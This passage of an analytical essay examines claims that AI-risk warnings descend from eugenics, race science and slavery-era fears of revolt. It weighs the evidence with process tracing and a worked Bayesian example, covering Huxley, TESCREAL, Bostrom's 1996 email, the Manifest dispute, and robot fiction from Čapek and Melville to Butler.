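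Ali could still reply with another of Mackie's examples. A cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He can't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so the defeat is overdetermined. The injury still caused the defeat, because it led to both misfortunes. In the same way, white crisis could have been behind several routes to the fear of AI, each sufficient on its own. A defender of Ali would then need to show that it was behind every route that was actually open, including the nuclear one.

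### Elective affinity

In 1904 and 1905, the German sociologist Max Weber described a looser kind of connection between Protestantism and capitalism, which he called "elective affinity", a term from chemistry. Two things have an elective affinity when they suit each other so well that people who hold one readily take to the other, and each then strengthens the other. They can have separate origins. Weber thought the anxious self-discipline of Calvinists suited early capitalism, but he denied that capitalism could only have come from the Reformation.

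This may be the most charitable way to read Ali. Transhumanism could have come from engineering and science fiction, and white anxiety from migration and decolonisation. People who felt that anxiety could then have found transhumanism unusually attractive, without anyone borrowing from Stoddard or Joachim. This reading could be tested by checking whether, among people who have heard the same amount about transhumanism, those who worry about the position of white people take it up more often than otherwise similar people who don't.

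Without a test of this kind, "affinity" means no more than resemblance. Frei conceded that Bernstein might not have needed the Fabians, but still wrote of the "causal significance" of the affinity between their ideas and his. Hyrkkänen replies that only the expression was new.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists use process tracing to judge causal claims about single cases, where nobody can run an experiment. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing*, a guide for evaluators of public programmes, describes the method as using clues within a case to decide between possible explanations. The political scientist James Mahoney, in an article whose abstract BetterEvaluation reproduces, lists three things the method can help establish: that the first event happened, that the later outcome happened, and that the first caused the second. Much writing on race and AI does well on the first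 two, showing that there was a literature of white crisis and that there is a fear of AI.

A hoop test is one that a true explanation should pass. A murder suspect who was abroad on the day is cleared, but being in town doesn't prove guilt. The simplest hoop test for influence is whether the supposed influence came first. A crisis dated to Trump and Brexit therefore can't explain Moravec's and Kurzweil's main books, which came earlier.

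Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while BetterEvaluation notes that failing one weakens the explanation without eliminating it. Such evidence is often missing even when the explanation is true. A letter in which an early writer on AI risk credited Stoddard with the idea of a final, unrecoverable collapse would be smoking-gun evidence. The less likely we would be to find such evidence if the explanation were false, the more it should persuade us.

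The other two tests are the "straw in the wind", which shifts confidence slightly either way, and the doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and rules out the rest. Most of the resemblances between apocalyptic scripture, racial panic and AI warnings are straw-in-the-wind evidence.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The difference between a straw and a smoking gun is easier to see in figures. All the figures here are invented. Suppose we are investigating whether racial writing influenced a particular author on AI, and we start at even odds, a probability of 50%. We then consider two pieces of evidence:

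| Evidence | Probability if there was influence | Probability if there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Shared imagery | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A documented borrowing | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Bayes' theorem tells us to multiply the odds by the first probability divided by the second.

- **We find shared imagery.** The odds become 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33 to 1. Belief in influence rises to about 57%.
- **We also find a borrowing.** We multiply by 0.2 ÷ 0.01, which is 20. The odds become about 26.7 to 1, and belief rises to about 96%.
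- **We search for a borrowing and find none.** We multiply instead by 0.8 ÷ 0.99. The odds fall to about 1.08 to 1, and belief falls to about 52%.

Shared imagery is weak evidence of influence because authors often use images such as floods, fires, masters and slaves without borrowing them. The failed search is weak evidence against influence because influence usually leaves no record that a historian can find. The search would be stronger evidence if the author had left complete diaries and annotated books. If a search of those papers had a 90% chance of finding a borrowing when there was influence, finding nothing would lower the probability of influence to about 12%, which would make the search a hoop test.

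The 96% depends heavily on the 0.01 probability of finding apparent borrowings where there was no influence. Authors sometimes quote a source for show, as Skinner warned, and if that probability were 0.05, the same discovery would bring us only to about 84%. The starting probability also matters. A reader who begins at 10% ends at about 75% after both pieces of evidence.

The calculation assumes that finding the imagery makes a borrowing no more or less likely, both if there was influence and if there was none. This is doubtful, since a borrowed passage usually includes imagery from its source. The error is small here because the borrowing alone would raise the probability of influence to about 95%. It becomes serious when a critic cites many parallels. Five parallels as strong as this one would raise the probability from 50% to about 81% if they were independent in this way, but five images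 that both writers took from the Book of Revelation are little stronger as evidence than one.

The 96% is also only the probability that there was *some* influence. An author who copied a sentence from Stoddard might have written the same book without it.

### Serving white dominance

The claim that AI warnings serve white dominance is about the warnings' effects rather than their origins, so it doesn't belong among the four levels. Racist origins are neither necessary nor sufficient for an idea to serve white dominance today.

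To explain why the warnings persist, the claim must show that the benefit helps produce more of them. Umbrella sellers profit from rain, for example, but their profits don't cause more rain. Suppose that a foundation's trustees prefer research on a future catastrophe to research on present discrimination, because research on the catastrophe doesn't challenge their own position. The researchers they pay write more, train students and advise governments, and the warnings multiply. In this case the benefit helps explain why the warnings persist, and an investigator could look for evidence in grant records, rejected applications and what researchers wrote before and after they received the money.

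Such an investigation could also weaken the critic's case. The warnings might have spread just as fast where nobody paid for them. Or the trustees might have protected their wealth with no regard to race, in which case the mechanism is real but the critic has misnamed it. Where wealth follows racial lines, the roles of wealth and race are hard to separate, but the critic can check whether wealthy non-white donors behave differently.

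### How a contribution claim becomes empty

Showing that white crisis contributed to the fear of AI is easier than showing that it was the main cause. A critic who claims only a contribution doesn't have to rank white crisis above religion, the Cold War or the actual behaviour of computers. But by that standard the transistor, cheap paperbacks and compulsory schooling also contributed, and none of those contributions would merit an article.

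A contribution claim is worth disputing only if it specifies what changed, for whom, and compared with what. Mackie argues that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question because it may ask why some human beings get the disease and others don't, or why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill. The virus explains the first difference but not the second. "What causes the fear of AI?" is incomplete in the same way. If a group of white engineers in California all grew up in the same racial order, that order cannot by itself explain why some of them are terrified of AI and others laugh at it. How strongly each of them feels that order is under threat might explain the difference, and a researcher could measure that.

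Three findings would count against a claim this specific: that alarm about AI rose and fell regardless of alarm about white decline, that people with no stake in white dominance independently came to fear AI just as much and for the same reasons, or that the other factors were enough to explain the fear. None of these would refute the vaguer claim that white crisis contributed in some way to some people's fear of AI.

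Defenders of a claim also have to accept such results, which the scholars who studied Bernstein found difficult. Bernstein repeatedly denied that the Fabians had been his model. One scholar found the denials too eager and too frequent to be convincing, and others pointed out that admitting to English influence would have ruined him politically in Germany. They may well be right about his motives. But if Bernstein would have denied the influence whether or not it was real, his denials aren't evidence for or against it. The same goes for an AI researcher who says they never thought about race.

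## Eugenics and the ranking of intelligence

Eugenics is better documented than most of the proposed routes from racial thinking to AI risk discourse. Eugenicists wanted to improve a population by controlling who reproduced, and many of them ranked races as well as individuals. Some of the people who later made human extinction a scholarly subject posted in the 1990s to a mailing list whose members argued about race and IQ, and records of those arguments survive. The proposed route runs from Victorian statistics through intelligence testing and the British biologist Julian Huxley to present-day writing on superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any person. Some of the links along it are well supported, but others rest on little more than a shared word.

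### How intelligence became a ranking

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), Stephen Cave asks what people have used the concept of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is. Aristotle used a related idea to defend slavery, arguing that people who lack reason are slaves by nature and are better off with a master. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans cared more about piety and birth. Cave dates the revival of Aristotle's argument to the seventeenth century, when colonisers needed to justify conquest and republicans needed to justify replacing hereditary rulers. Both appealed to mental ability, so the modern form of the idea had egalitarian as well as colonial uses from the start.

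The English scientist Francis Galton tried to show in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that mental ability is inherited and determines who succeeds in life. He later coined the word "eugenics" for the science of giving "the more suitable races or strains of blood" an advantage over the rest.

The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find schoolchildren who needed special help, not to rank everyone else. American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a ranking. Lewis Terman of Stanford published an expanded version in 1916 and predicted that research would find "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, these psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits, and Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to place "the Nordic race group" at one extreme of American intelligence and Black Americans at the other.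 His 1923 book contributed to much stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from eastern and central Europe just as Nazism was growing. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

Along with the ranking, psychologists supplied the fear that less able people have more children and so lower the population's overall ability. Winston (2020), in *Scientific Racism and North American Psychology*, describes how intelligence testing became linked to this idea of "dysgenic reproduction". Eugenicists used "dysgenic" as the opposite of "eugenic".

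Demographers, like psychologists, were heavily involved in the eugenics movement, according to *Demography and the rise, apparent fall, and resurgence of eugenics* (Sear, 2021). Most of them rejected eugenics in the decades after the Second World War, but Sear thinks it is now creeping back into academic discussion. Knowing that a field had eugenicist founders therefore doesn't tell us whether it has since dropped their doctrine or returned to it.

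### Julian Huxley and the word "transhumanism"

Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, for the belief that the human species could transcend itself as a whole. Globaia, which has published a guide to the movements involved, states that he developed the idea while he was president of the British Eugenics Society, but he held that office later, from 1959 to 1962. Even so, he supported eugenics for decades, and *Robert Millikan, Japanese Internment, and Eugenics* (2023) includes him among the scientists who were still arguing for it in the 1960s.

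It is less clear that Huxley passed on a ranking of races. The philosopher Émile Torres, one of transhumanism's harshest critics, acknowledges in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* that the rise of Nazism persuaded Huxley that eugenicists should reject racism. In 1939 Huxley and the left-wing geneticists Hermann Muller and J. B. S. Haldane signed a manifesto that condemned race prejudice and called for "conscious selection" in human evolution for health, intelligence and prosocial behaviour. Such a programme could still do terrible things to poor and disabled people. But Huxley had publicly tried to rid eugenics of racism, which weakens the case for tracing a specifically racial inheritance through him.

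The next link, from Huxley to the Extropians, is weaker. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, and it became the centre of the first organised transhumanist movement. The Extropians were libertarians who wanted to expand intelligence, lifespan and human powers without limit. They shared the word "transhumanism" and an ambition with Huxley, but many people have wanted to defeat ageing without any influence from the Eugenics Society, so a historian would need evidence that the Extropians got the ambition from him.

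Torres relies on a verbal parallel to connect Huxley with later writers. Huxley wrote that humanity would be "consciously fulfilling its real destiny", and Torres claims that the philosopher Toby Ord uses "almost the exact same words" in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. Ord's phrase is "fulfill our long-term potential", which shares only the verb with Huxley's. Both men do, however, look forward to people becoming something more than human.

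### Gebru and Torres's argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Torres published the fullest version of the eugenics thesis in a 2024 article called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They ask why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could take on almost any intellectual task. Their answer, in the words of DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that the values behind much of this effort are "rooted in" the eugenics tradition. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the argument for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a piece also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in enough detail to set it out in steps.

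1. Galton's followers, the "first wave" of eugenics, tried to improve the human stock over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others.
2. A "second wave" began in the 1990s, when biotechnology seemed to make improvement possible within a single generation.
3. Transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, belongs to this second wave.
4. Six other movements are closely connected to it. Extropianism is its libertarian branch. Singularitarians expect runaway machine intelligence, and cosmists want intelligent life to remake the universe. Rationalists try to train human reasoning, effective altruists use evidence to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. The initials of all seven spell TESCREAL.
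5. The seven movements share members, discriminatory attitudes, a preoccupation with IQ, and a picture of the future in which AGI brings either utopia or doom.
6. Billionaires who sympathise with the bundle have given it tens of billions of dollars, and this money has motivated much of the work on AGI.
7. The products are unsafe, because nobody can design proper tests for a system with no defined purpose, and marginalised people bear most of the harm. Talk of existential risk meanwhile lets the companies present themselves as guardians of safety.

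The abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, states that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain in the movement "as a result" of these roots. This is a strong causal claim, and a list of people with those attitudes would not establish it, because the attitudes might have come from elsewhere.

Step 7 includes a good point that doesn't depend on the other six. If a company can't say what a system is for, its engineers can't say what would count as failure. One can oppose AGI on these grounds without invoking the history of eugenics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) more or less makes this case. It lists six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, such as an illusion of consensus and a presumption that the goal is value-neutral.

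The thesis is also mainly about people who want to build AGI. Gebru and Torres connect it to people who fear AGI by treating the two attitudes as sides of the same coin. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness, goes further and traces the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement itself to second-wave eugenics. It says the threat of apocalypse has not stopped members of the bundle from building AGI, but "animates their quest to develop it first". That fairly describes some companies, but not people who think nobody should develop AGI.

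### Shared people

The personal connections are the best-documented part of the thesis. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s, and Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. People did carry ideas from organised transhumanism into writing about AI risk.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts much of the overlap Torres describes, but objects that Torres treats shared premises as a shared creed. Brennan's example is Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Torres and Gebru count as TESCREALists. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. They agree on other things, including that the human mind isn't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans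 and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. The term "liberal democracy" is useful for describing what the parties share, but not for predicting how either will vote.

This counts against step 5, because if two members of the bundle can draw opposite conclusions about AGI, membership alone can't explain why someone fears it. Brennan adds that effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. But the essay never addresses the charge of eugenics, which is the more damaging half of the thesis, and much of it is about Torres's own hostility to economic growth.

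James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, address eugenics and racism in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of Gebru and Torres's dislike of Silicon Valley's elites. But they argue that each of the seven philosophies in the acronym has a progressive wing which the critics ignore, and that linking futurists to racists and the political right is how conspiracy theorists reason. The two were still arguing against the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

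The first objection is better than the second, the charge of conspiracy theorizing. Haldane and Muller are good evidence that people can want to remake humanity without wanting white rule, though they are awkward examples for Hughes and Sennesh because both men were also eugenicists. On the second objection, Gebru and Torres document public memberships and donations, and they accept, as a conspiracy theorist probably wouldn't, that many people working on AGI don't know how close they are to these movements.

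### Shared concepts

Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres trace the bundle's "obsession with IQ" to first-wave eugenicists and point to its members' support for Charles Murray. Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), which *Eugenic Visuality* (2019) interprets as bringing Galton's eugenics back into American politics.

The most striking example is PELTIV, an internal metric for scoring people that Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described the Centre for Effective Altruism as having tested. Candidates lost points for an IQ of 100 and could earn them only for an IQ above 120. According to Globaia's summary, people who worked on AI could score highest, while work on poverty or climate counted for little. An organisation that took AI risk seriously did rank people by measured intelligence. But the ranking was a choice about whom to cultivate, and someone could reject it while sharing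 all of its designers' beliefs about AI.

The IQ scale also appears in technical writing on enhancement. In a 2014 paper, Bostrom considered selecting embryos for genes associated with intelligence and repeating the process over ten generations, with possible gains of up to 130 IQ points. Galton would have understood the proposal. It treats intelligence as heritable and as a quantity that can keep rising beyond the human range. The second idea resembles the usual picture of superintelligence.

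Cave has the most developed account of how the old concept might influence the new fear. He suggests five effects on debates about AI:

- People exaggerate the importance of intelligence. An article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, for instance, called everything civilisation has to offer "a product of human intelligence".
- Fields that prize "brilliance", including computer science, attract or admit fewer women and African Americans.
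- Engineers present AI as a way to master nature, even as the remedy for an environmental crisis that the wish for mastery helped to cause.
- Commentators worry about lawyers losing their jobs, when poor and marginalised people are more likely to suffer from automated systems.
- People who think that the clever are entitled to rule expect cleverer machines to rule them.

The last effect bears on extinction warnings. Cave argues that affluent white men have justified their position for centuries by claiming superior intelligence, and so have the most to lose from something more intelligent than they are. In his view, they must either yield to the machines or abandon the belief that superior intelligence justifies power. People whom this elite already dominates may find the prospect of being dominated less novel.

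The explanation is clever, and Cave openly calls the continuing influence of the old ideology his "assumption". According to a report by CSaP, a science policy centre at Cambridge, he said in a talk that doomsday views of AI stem "in part" from how people have understood intelligence. But his explanation does not easily account for Andreessen, who belongs to the same elite as the men who fear AI and is delighted by it. A researcher could test it by asking engineers how much of their self-respect rests on being clever, then checking whether those who answer "most of it" fear AI more than their colleagues do. Without such evidence, Cave has explained why someone in that position *might* fear AI, but not who does.

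Cave's first point may matter more to whether the warning is true. In the eighteenth century, people thought that civilisation depended on industriousness and frugality, and even Galton believed that achievement took zeal and hard work as well as ability. If intelligence accounts for less of human success than Hawking and his co-authors supposed, a very intelligent machine might have less power than they feared. This objection challenges a premise of the warning and would be equally strong without Galton.

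### Shared values

Transhumanists say they have renounced what was wrong with the old eugenics. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom mostly wrote, condemns coercion and rejects the "racialist and classist assumptions" of last century's programmes. Torres thinks their record contradicts this. In one pamphlet, a group of Extropians at MIT told new students that the average woman there, and the average member of an "underrepresented" minority, was less intelligent than other students. On the main mailing list, one participant wished for the separation of the white and Black races. Others on the list objected, and some worried that the media would brand transhumanists as racists or neo-Nazis.

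Part of the dispute is over the definition of "eugenics". If it covers any deliberate improvement of human traits, then transhumanism is eugenics, and so is screening embryos for serious disease, which many countries allow. If it means controlling who reproduces, as it did for Terman, then building a machine isn't eugenics, because it doesn't affect who has children. Gebru and Torres link AGI to eugenics on the grounds that eugenicists and AGI's builders both want to create superior beings. That similarity is real, but much of the horror attached to the word "eugenics" comes from forced sterilisation, which building AGI doesn't involve.

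The field's founding document, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), contains better evidence of shared values. Its existential catastrophes include "crunches", in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses its chance of becoming "posthuman". A world of healthy people who never enhanced themselves could count. Only someone who already valued the transhumanist future would draw the line there, so transhumanism did shape this part of the concept of existential risk. It did not have to shape the part about extinction, which Bostrom puts in a separate category called "bangs", since people can object to being killed without wanting a posthuman future.

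### "Dysgenic" pressures

The passage critics quote most from Bostrom's 2002 article appears under the heading "'Dysgenic' pressures". In it, he suggests that advanced society may need enough "intellectually talented individuals", and says that in some places people with more intellectual achievement seem to have fewer children. He writes that if this selection continued long enough, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

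Torres cites this as proof that Bostrom regarded dysgenic pressures as an existential risk, and finds a racial meaning in the words "in some places", because white fertility was lower than that of other groups at the time. Bostrom doesn't mention race in the passage. Torres also stops quoting before Bostrom gives his reasons for not worrying:

- IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, although it was unsettled whether this reflected real gains in important intellectual functions.
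- Genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life.
- Natural human evolution is so slow that other developments will have made the issue "moot".

He also thinks crunches as a group are much less likely than bangs. The passage is one entry in a long list that includes the shutdown of a simulated universe, and he mostly dismisses the scenario it describes.

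Still, the critics are right to find it revealing. Bostrom adopted a eugenicist worry and its name, though he put the name in quotation marks, and his second reason not to be alarmed is a technology that many people would call eugenic. Torres reports that Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg repeated the claim about IQ and fertility in a later book chapter, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores and family sizes of white and non-white people. These citations show that research on dysgenic fertility reached the literature on existential risk.

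The worry about dysgenic decline didn't carry over into the warning about AI. The two worries conflict, because a person who expects superintelligence within decades has no reason to care what birth rates will do to the gene pool over centuries. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander has argued publicly that dysgenic decline is probably real, but he also concluded that it is too slow to be apocalyptic. Torres quotes Yudkowsky's 2019 remark about falling IQ scores in Norway as a sign of the community's attitudes. Yudkowsky knew the vocabulary, but he used it to reject the explanation, saying that the decline is *not* "due to immigration or dysgenic reproduction".

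### The 1996 email

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, wrote to the Extropian list that Black people are "more stupid than whites", adding that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He also wrote that he didn't dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly, and used a racial slur to illustrate how most listeners would take the sentence. The message was about blunt communication, which he thought list members would appreciate more than outsiders.

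Bostrom published the email himself in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he calls it "disgusting", says it doesn't represent his views "then or now", and notes that he apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He attributes some disparities in cognitive capacity to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care, which he considers deeply unfair. He raises the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups but leaves it to others, saying it is "not my area of expertise". He says he doesn't support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favours giving parents wide choice about genetic screening and some forms of enhancement.

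Many readers found the apology worse than silence. Torres pointed out that its text repudiates the email without plainly denying the claim about intelligence. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who had almost never posted there described debating race and IQ as "exceptionally emotionally tough" and declined to argue at length in the comments. Such an episode can affect who stays in a field, whatever it reveals about the field's ideas.

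Oxford, where Bostrom was a professor, condemned the email's language and opened an investigation, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Nick Bostrom*. In August 2023 the university told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed his apology was sincere, according to a passage he has added to the apology.

The email is strong evidence of what one influential man was willing to write at 23, but weak evidence about the fear of AI. It shows that a future theorist of AI risk made a racial claim, but it doesn't connect that claim to AI risk. Showing a link would require finding a step in his later argument about machines that makes less sense without the racial claim.

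### Race science and the Manifest dispute

Some of the connections are recent. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* describes how advocates of scientific racism have renamed it "human biodiversity" and found a new audience in the technology industry.

In June 2024 the *Guardian* reported that Manifest, a forecasting conference, had given a platform to several people with links to race science or eugenics. One was Richard Hanania, a political writer who has disavowed racist material he published in the past. The conference took place at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley whose owners also run LessWrong, the main rationalist website. In a long argument that followed on the Effective Altruism Forum, some people thought the invitations would drive others away, while defenders thought an event about prediction should tolerate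 speakers with unpopular opinions on unrelated subjects.

The dispute is good evidence that race-science advocates were welcome at events where people also discussed AI risk. It would be stronger evidence that the ideas are linked if those advocates were more worried about AI than the other guests. The overlap could also arise because a community that prides itself on hearing out widely ridiculed opinions attracts both racists and people who think AI will kill everyone, without either belief leading to the other. This doesn't excuse the organisers, who could have held the same event with different speakers.

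The story of AI's eugenic ancestry has reached a wider public. Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine* showed at Sundance in January 2026. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, recommends a book on the legacies of eugenics as an antidote to both "AI hype and doomerism". Nobody has yet filled the gap in this history between Huxley and the Extropians.

### Does the warning need a ranking of people?

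Bostrom describes the danger from AI in a single paragraph of his 2002 article. His example, which resembles the paperclip one, is a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He compares the machine with humanity as a whole, so the danger he describes would be the same if every human group had exactly the same abilities, or if Binet had never designed an intelligence test.

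Common definitions of AGI work the same way. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* distinguishes AGI by its generality, meaning its ability to learn new skills and carry knowledge from one setting to another. Both definitions are about performance on tasks. We can know that a chess program beats every living player without a theory of why some people or nations play better than others.

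A critic could reply that "outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. An AI that writes better software than the average adult is not a great threat, so the warning usually assumes a comparison with experts. That comparison requires some individuals to be better than others at some tasks, but it doesn't require the difference to be innate, to follow race, or to be captured by one number.

Yudkowsky uses a ranking of individuals in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. He complains that people picture a scale of intelligence running from the village idiot to Einstein, when the two men would be almost the same point on a scale that included mice and possible machines. His argument works best if differences between people are tiny, whereas the eugenicists had to believe they were enormous.

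The warning's idea of a single scale of intelligence may owe something to intelligence testing. Many versions assume that a system which gets better at AI research will thereby get better at strategy, persuasion and everything else. If abilities don't improve together, the most sudden versions of the catastrophe become less likely. An engineer can check whether they do by measuring the systems. Psychologists' evidence about people wouldn't settle the question, because machines may be built quite differently. The warning also doesn't depend on a single scale, because a machine that was excellent at programming, deception and breaking into computers but very bad at poetry could still be very hard to switch off.

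One can even urge caution about AGI while doubting that intelligence is worth much. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence, that mass extinctions don't spare clever species, and that general intelligence creates new threats to the species that has it. It concludes that the value of general intelligence is an open question, and that this uncertainty is a reason to be careful about building more of it.

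### How far each link goes

The links in this route differ widely in strength, so the four levels of claim, from co-occurrence up to difference-making, help to sort the evidence.

| Link | Level reached | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Eugenics to Huxley's transhumanism | Transmission, within one man's work | The ranking of races, which he had rejected |
| Huxley to the Extropians | Resemblance and a shared word | Evidence that the founders drew on him |
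| Extropians to writers on AI risk | Transmission, through Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Evidence that racial beliefs shaped the warning |
| Transhumanism to the definition of existential risk | Difference-making, for the loss of a posthuman future | Any effect on the part about extinction |
| IQ testing to superintelligence | Resemblance, and transmission in work on embryo selection | Evidence that the warning depends on a single scale |
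| Race-science advocates to alarm about AI | Co-occurrence | A comparison with similar communities |

The claim that fear of AI inherits a ranking of races from Galton holds only if that ranking was passed on at every step between them. The ambition to improve humanity may well have been passed on this way. The racial ranking seems to have entered the discourse separately, through people who held racist beliefs or were willing to entertain them, and it is hard to find a point at which it became part of the argument about AI risk.

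The argument could also have arisen without this history. In 1951, 37 years before the Extropy Institute was founded, the British computing pioneer Alan Turing told an audience that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control. Eugenics had many supporters in Britain during his lifetime and could have influenced him, but he reached his conclusion by thinking about what machines might learn to do.

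Eugenics more plausibly influenced the institutions around the argument. An organisation that deducts points for an average IQ will recruit different people from one that doesn't, and those recruits will decide which dangers to study and whose objections are intelligent enough to answer.

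## Slavery and the story of machine revolt

Most people first meet the idea of machines turning on their makers in fiction, where the machines are usually servants who rise against their masters. Several scholars think this plot comes from slavery, which would mean that people who fear AI have unknowingly taken on slaveholders' fear of revolt. Race could then have entered AI risk discourse through plays and films, independently of eugenicists. There is good evidence that slavery shaped some of these stories, but it is much less clear that they shaped the argument about AI.

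### Čapek's Robots

The word "robot" became known through Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play that opened in Prague in January 1921. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word, which comes from *robota*, the unpaid labour that Czech serfs owed their lords until 1848. Lords and serfs were both white, so the word comes from a form of bondage that was not based on race.

A company on a remote island makes the Robots from artificial living matter, not machinery, and sells them around the world as workers and soldiers. At first they feel nothing and wear themselves out without complaint. The company's scientist, Dr Gall, then gives a few hundred of them more human qualities. One of these, Radius, works in the library and reads a lot of history. He smashes some statues, refuses to work and tells the manager's wife, Helena, "I don't want a master", and then "I want to be master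 over people". The Robots organise and kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

This revolt depends on Gall's changes, since the unaltered Robots had no grievance. But the play also contains a slower catastrophe that needs no revolt. By the second act women have stopped having children, apparently because Robots have made people superfluous. The universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering Robots. When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete stop, Gall answers, "No one has courage." This failure to stop production is closer to present-day worries about competition between AI companies than anything Radius says.

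*Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012) found that Americans mostly took the play's Robots for industrial workers. The Russian Revolution was then only five years old. Union and radical writers often sided with the Robots. Rosa Knuuti of the Industrial Workers of the World explained that the "people" the Robots kill are the ruling class, and an electrical workers' journal wrote approvingly that the Robots had "formed a union". Mainstream critics tended to see them as a mindless mob.

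In October 1922, within a week of reviewing the New York production, one of those critics, John Corbin of the *New York Times*, wrote that the play "concretely symbolized" the themes of Stoddard's new book, *The Revolt Against Civilization*. Stoddard blamed revolutions on "inferior, and degenerate elements" who hated their superiors, and blamed philanthropy for keeping such people alive. So at least one influential American understood the first robot revolt through the work of a leading theorist of white decline. Corbin, not Čapek, made this connection, since Čapek had written the play two years before the book came out. Corbin also drew more on Stoddard's fear of the lower classes at home than on Stoddard's fear of Asia.

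### The mechanical servant in America

American companies soon adopted the image of the robot as a slave but left out the revolt. In 1926 General Electric ran an advertisement headlined "Slaves", with a drawing of a dark-skinned man carrying a heavy load. The company wrote that electric motors "are America's slaves". As Higbie points out, this encouraged readers to picture themselves as slave owners, some sixty years after abolition.

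The journal Glass Bead reproduces a 1931 photograph of "Rastus Robot, the mechanical negro" with its developer, S. M. Kinter, who is playing the Swiss archer William Tell. "Rastus" was a stock name for a cheerful Black servant in minstrel shows and advertising. The historian Dustin Abnet, whom the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes, writes that Americans turned Čapek's rebellious robot into "a tamed electro-mechanical slave".

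Race is explicit in the advertisement and the photograph, but both express comfort rather than fear. General Electric would hardly have compared its motors to slaves if it had expected customers to worry about an uprising. The comfort may have concealed fear, since slaveholders had also told themselves that their slaves were contented, but Rastus alone is not enough evidence of that. During the Depression, the usual complaint about robots was that they took people's jobs.

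### Slave reprisals and machine fiction

In the essay accompanying the photograph, the literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei argues that the revolt plot "grew directly out of" nineteenth-century anxieties about slave reprisals, along with fears of colonial resistance and workers' insurrections. He names Mary Shelley, Herman Melville, Samuel Butler and Čapek as the writers who shaped it.

Chude-Sokei sees more in common between fictional machines and slaves than their behaviour. Slavery classed people as objects, and after emancipation American law had to recognise them as persons. He thinks white people are repeating a question their ancestors asked about Black people when they now wonder whether an object might become a person, and what would happen to white people if it did. He says the comparison has become so familiar that nobody notices it.

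The essay asserts this descent more than it documents it, and the writers it names fit the theory to very different degrees.

Melville's "The Bell-Tower" (1855) is the best example of a machine story shaped by slavery. In it, an architect builds a mechanical figure to strike a great bell. The story first appeared in a magazine, with an epigraph that likened the powers people harness to "negroes" who, "while serving, plot revenge". Melville published *Benito Cereno*, about a revolt on a slave ship, in the same year, so he plainly had slavery in mind. Yet his machine doesn't plot. It comes forward to strike the bell at the appointed hour, as its maker intended, and kills the architect because he is standing in the way. Melville calls it a blind slave that obeyed its lord and "in obedience, slew him".

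Butler doesn't fit the story of slave revolt well. He expected machines to evolve faster than people and end up ruling them, much as people rule horses and dogs, and he thought they would probably treat people quite well. Yet Butler is the author whom early scientific writers on the danger cited. Turing mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon* in his 1951 talk, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed Butler's predictions in 1960. The path from Victorian fiction to technical warnings is therefore documented, but Turing and Wiener took from that fiction a story about evolution rather than revenge.

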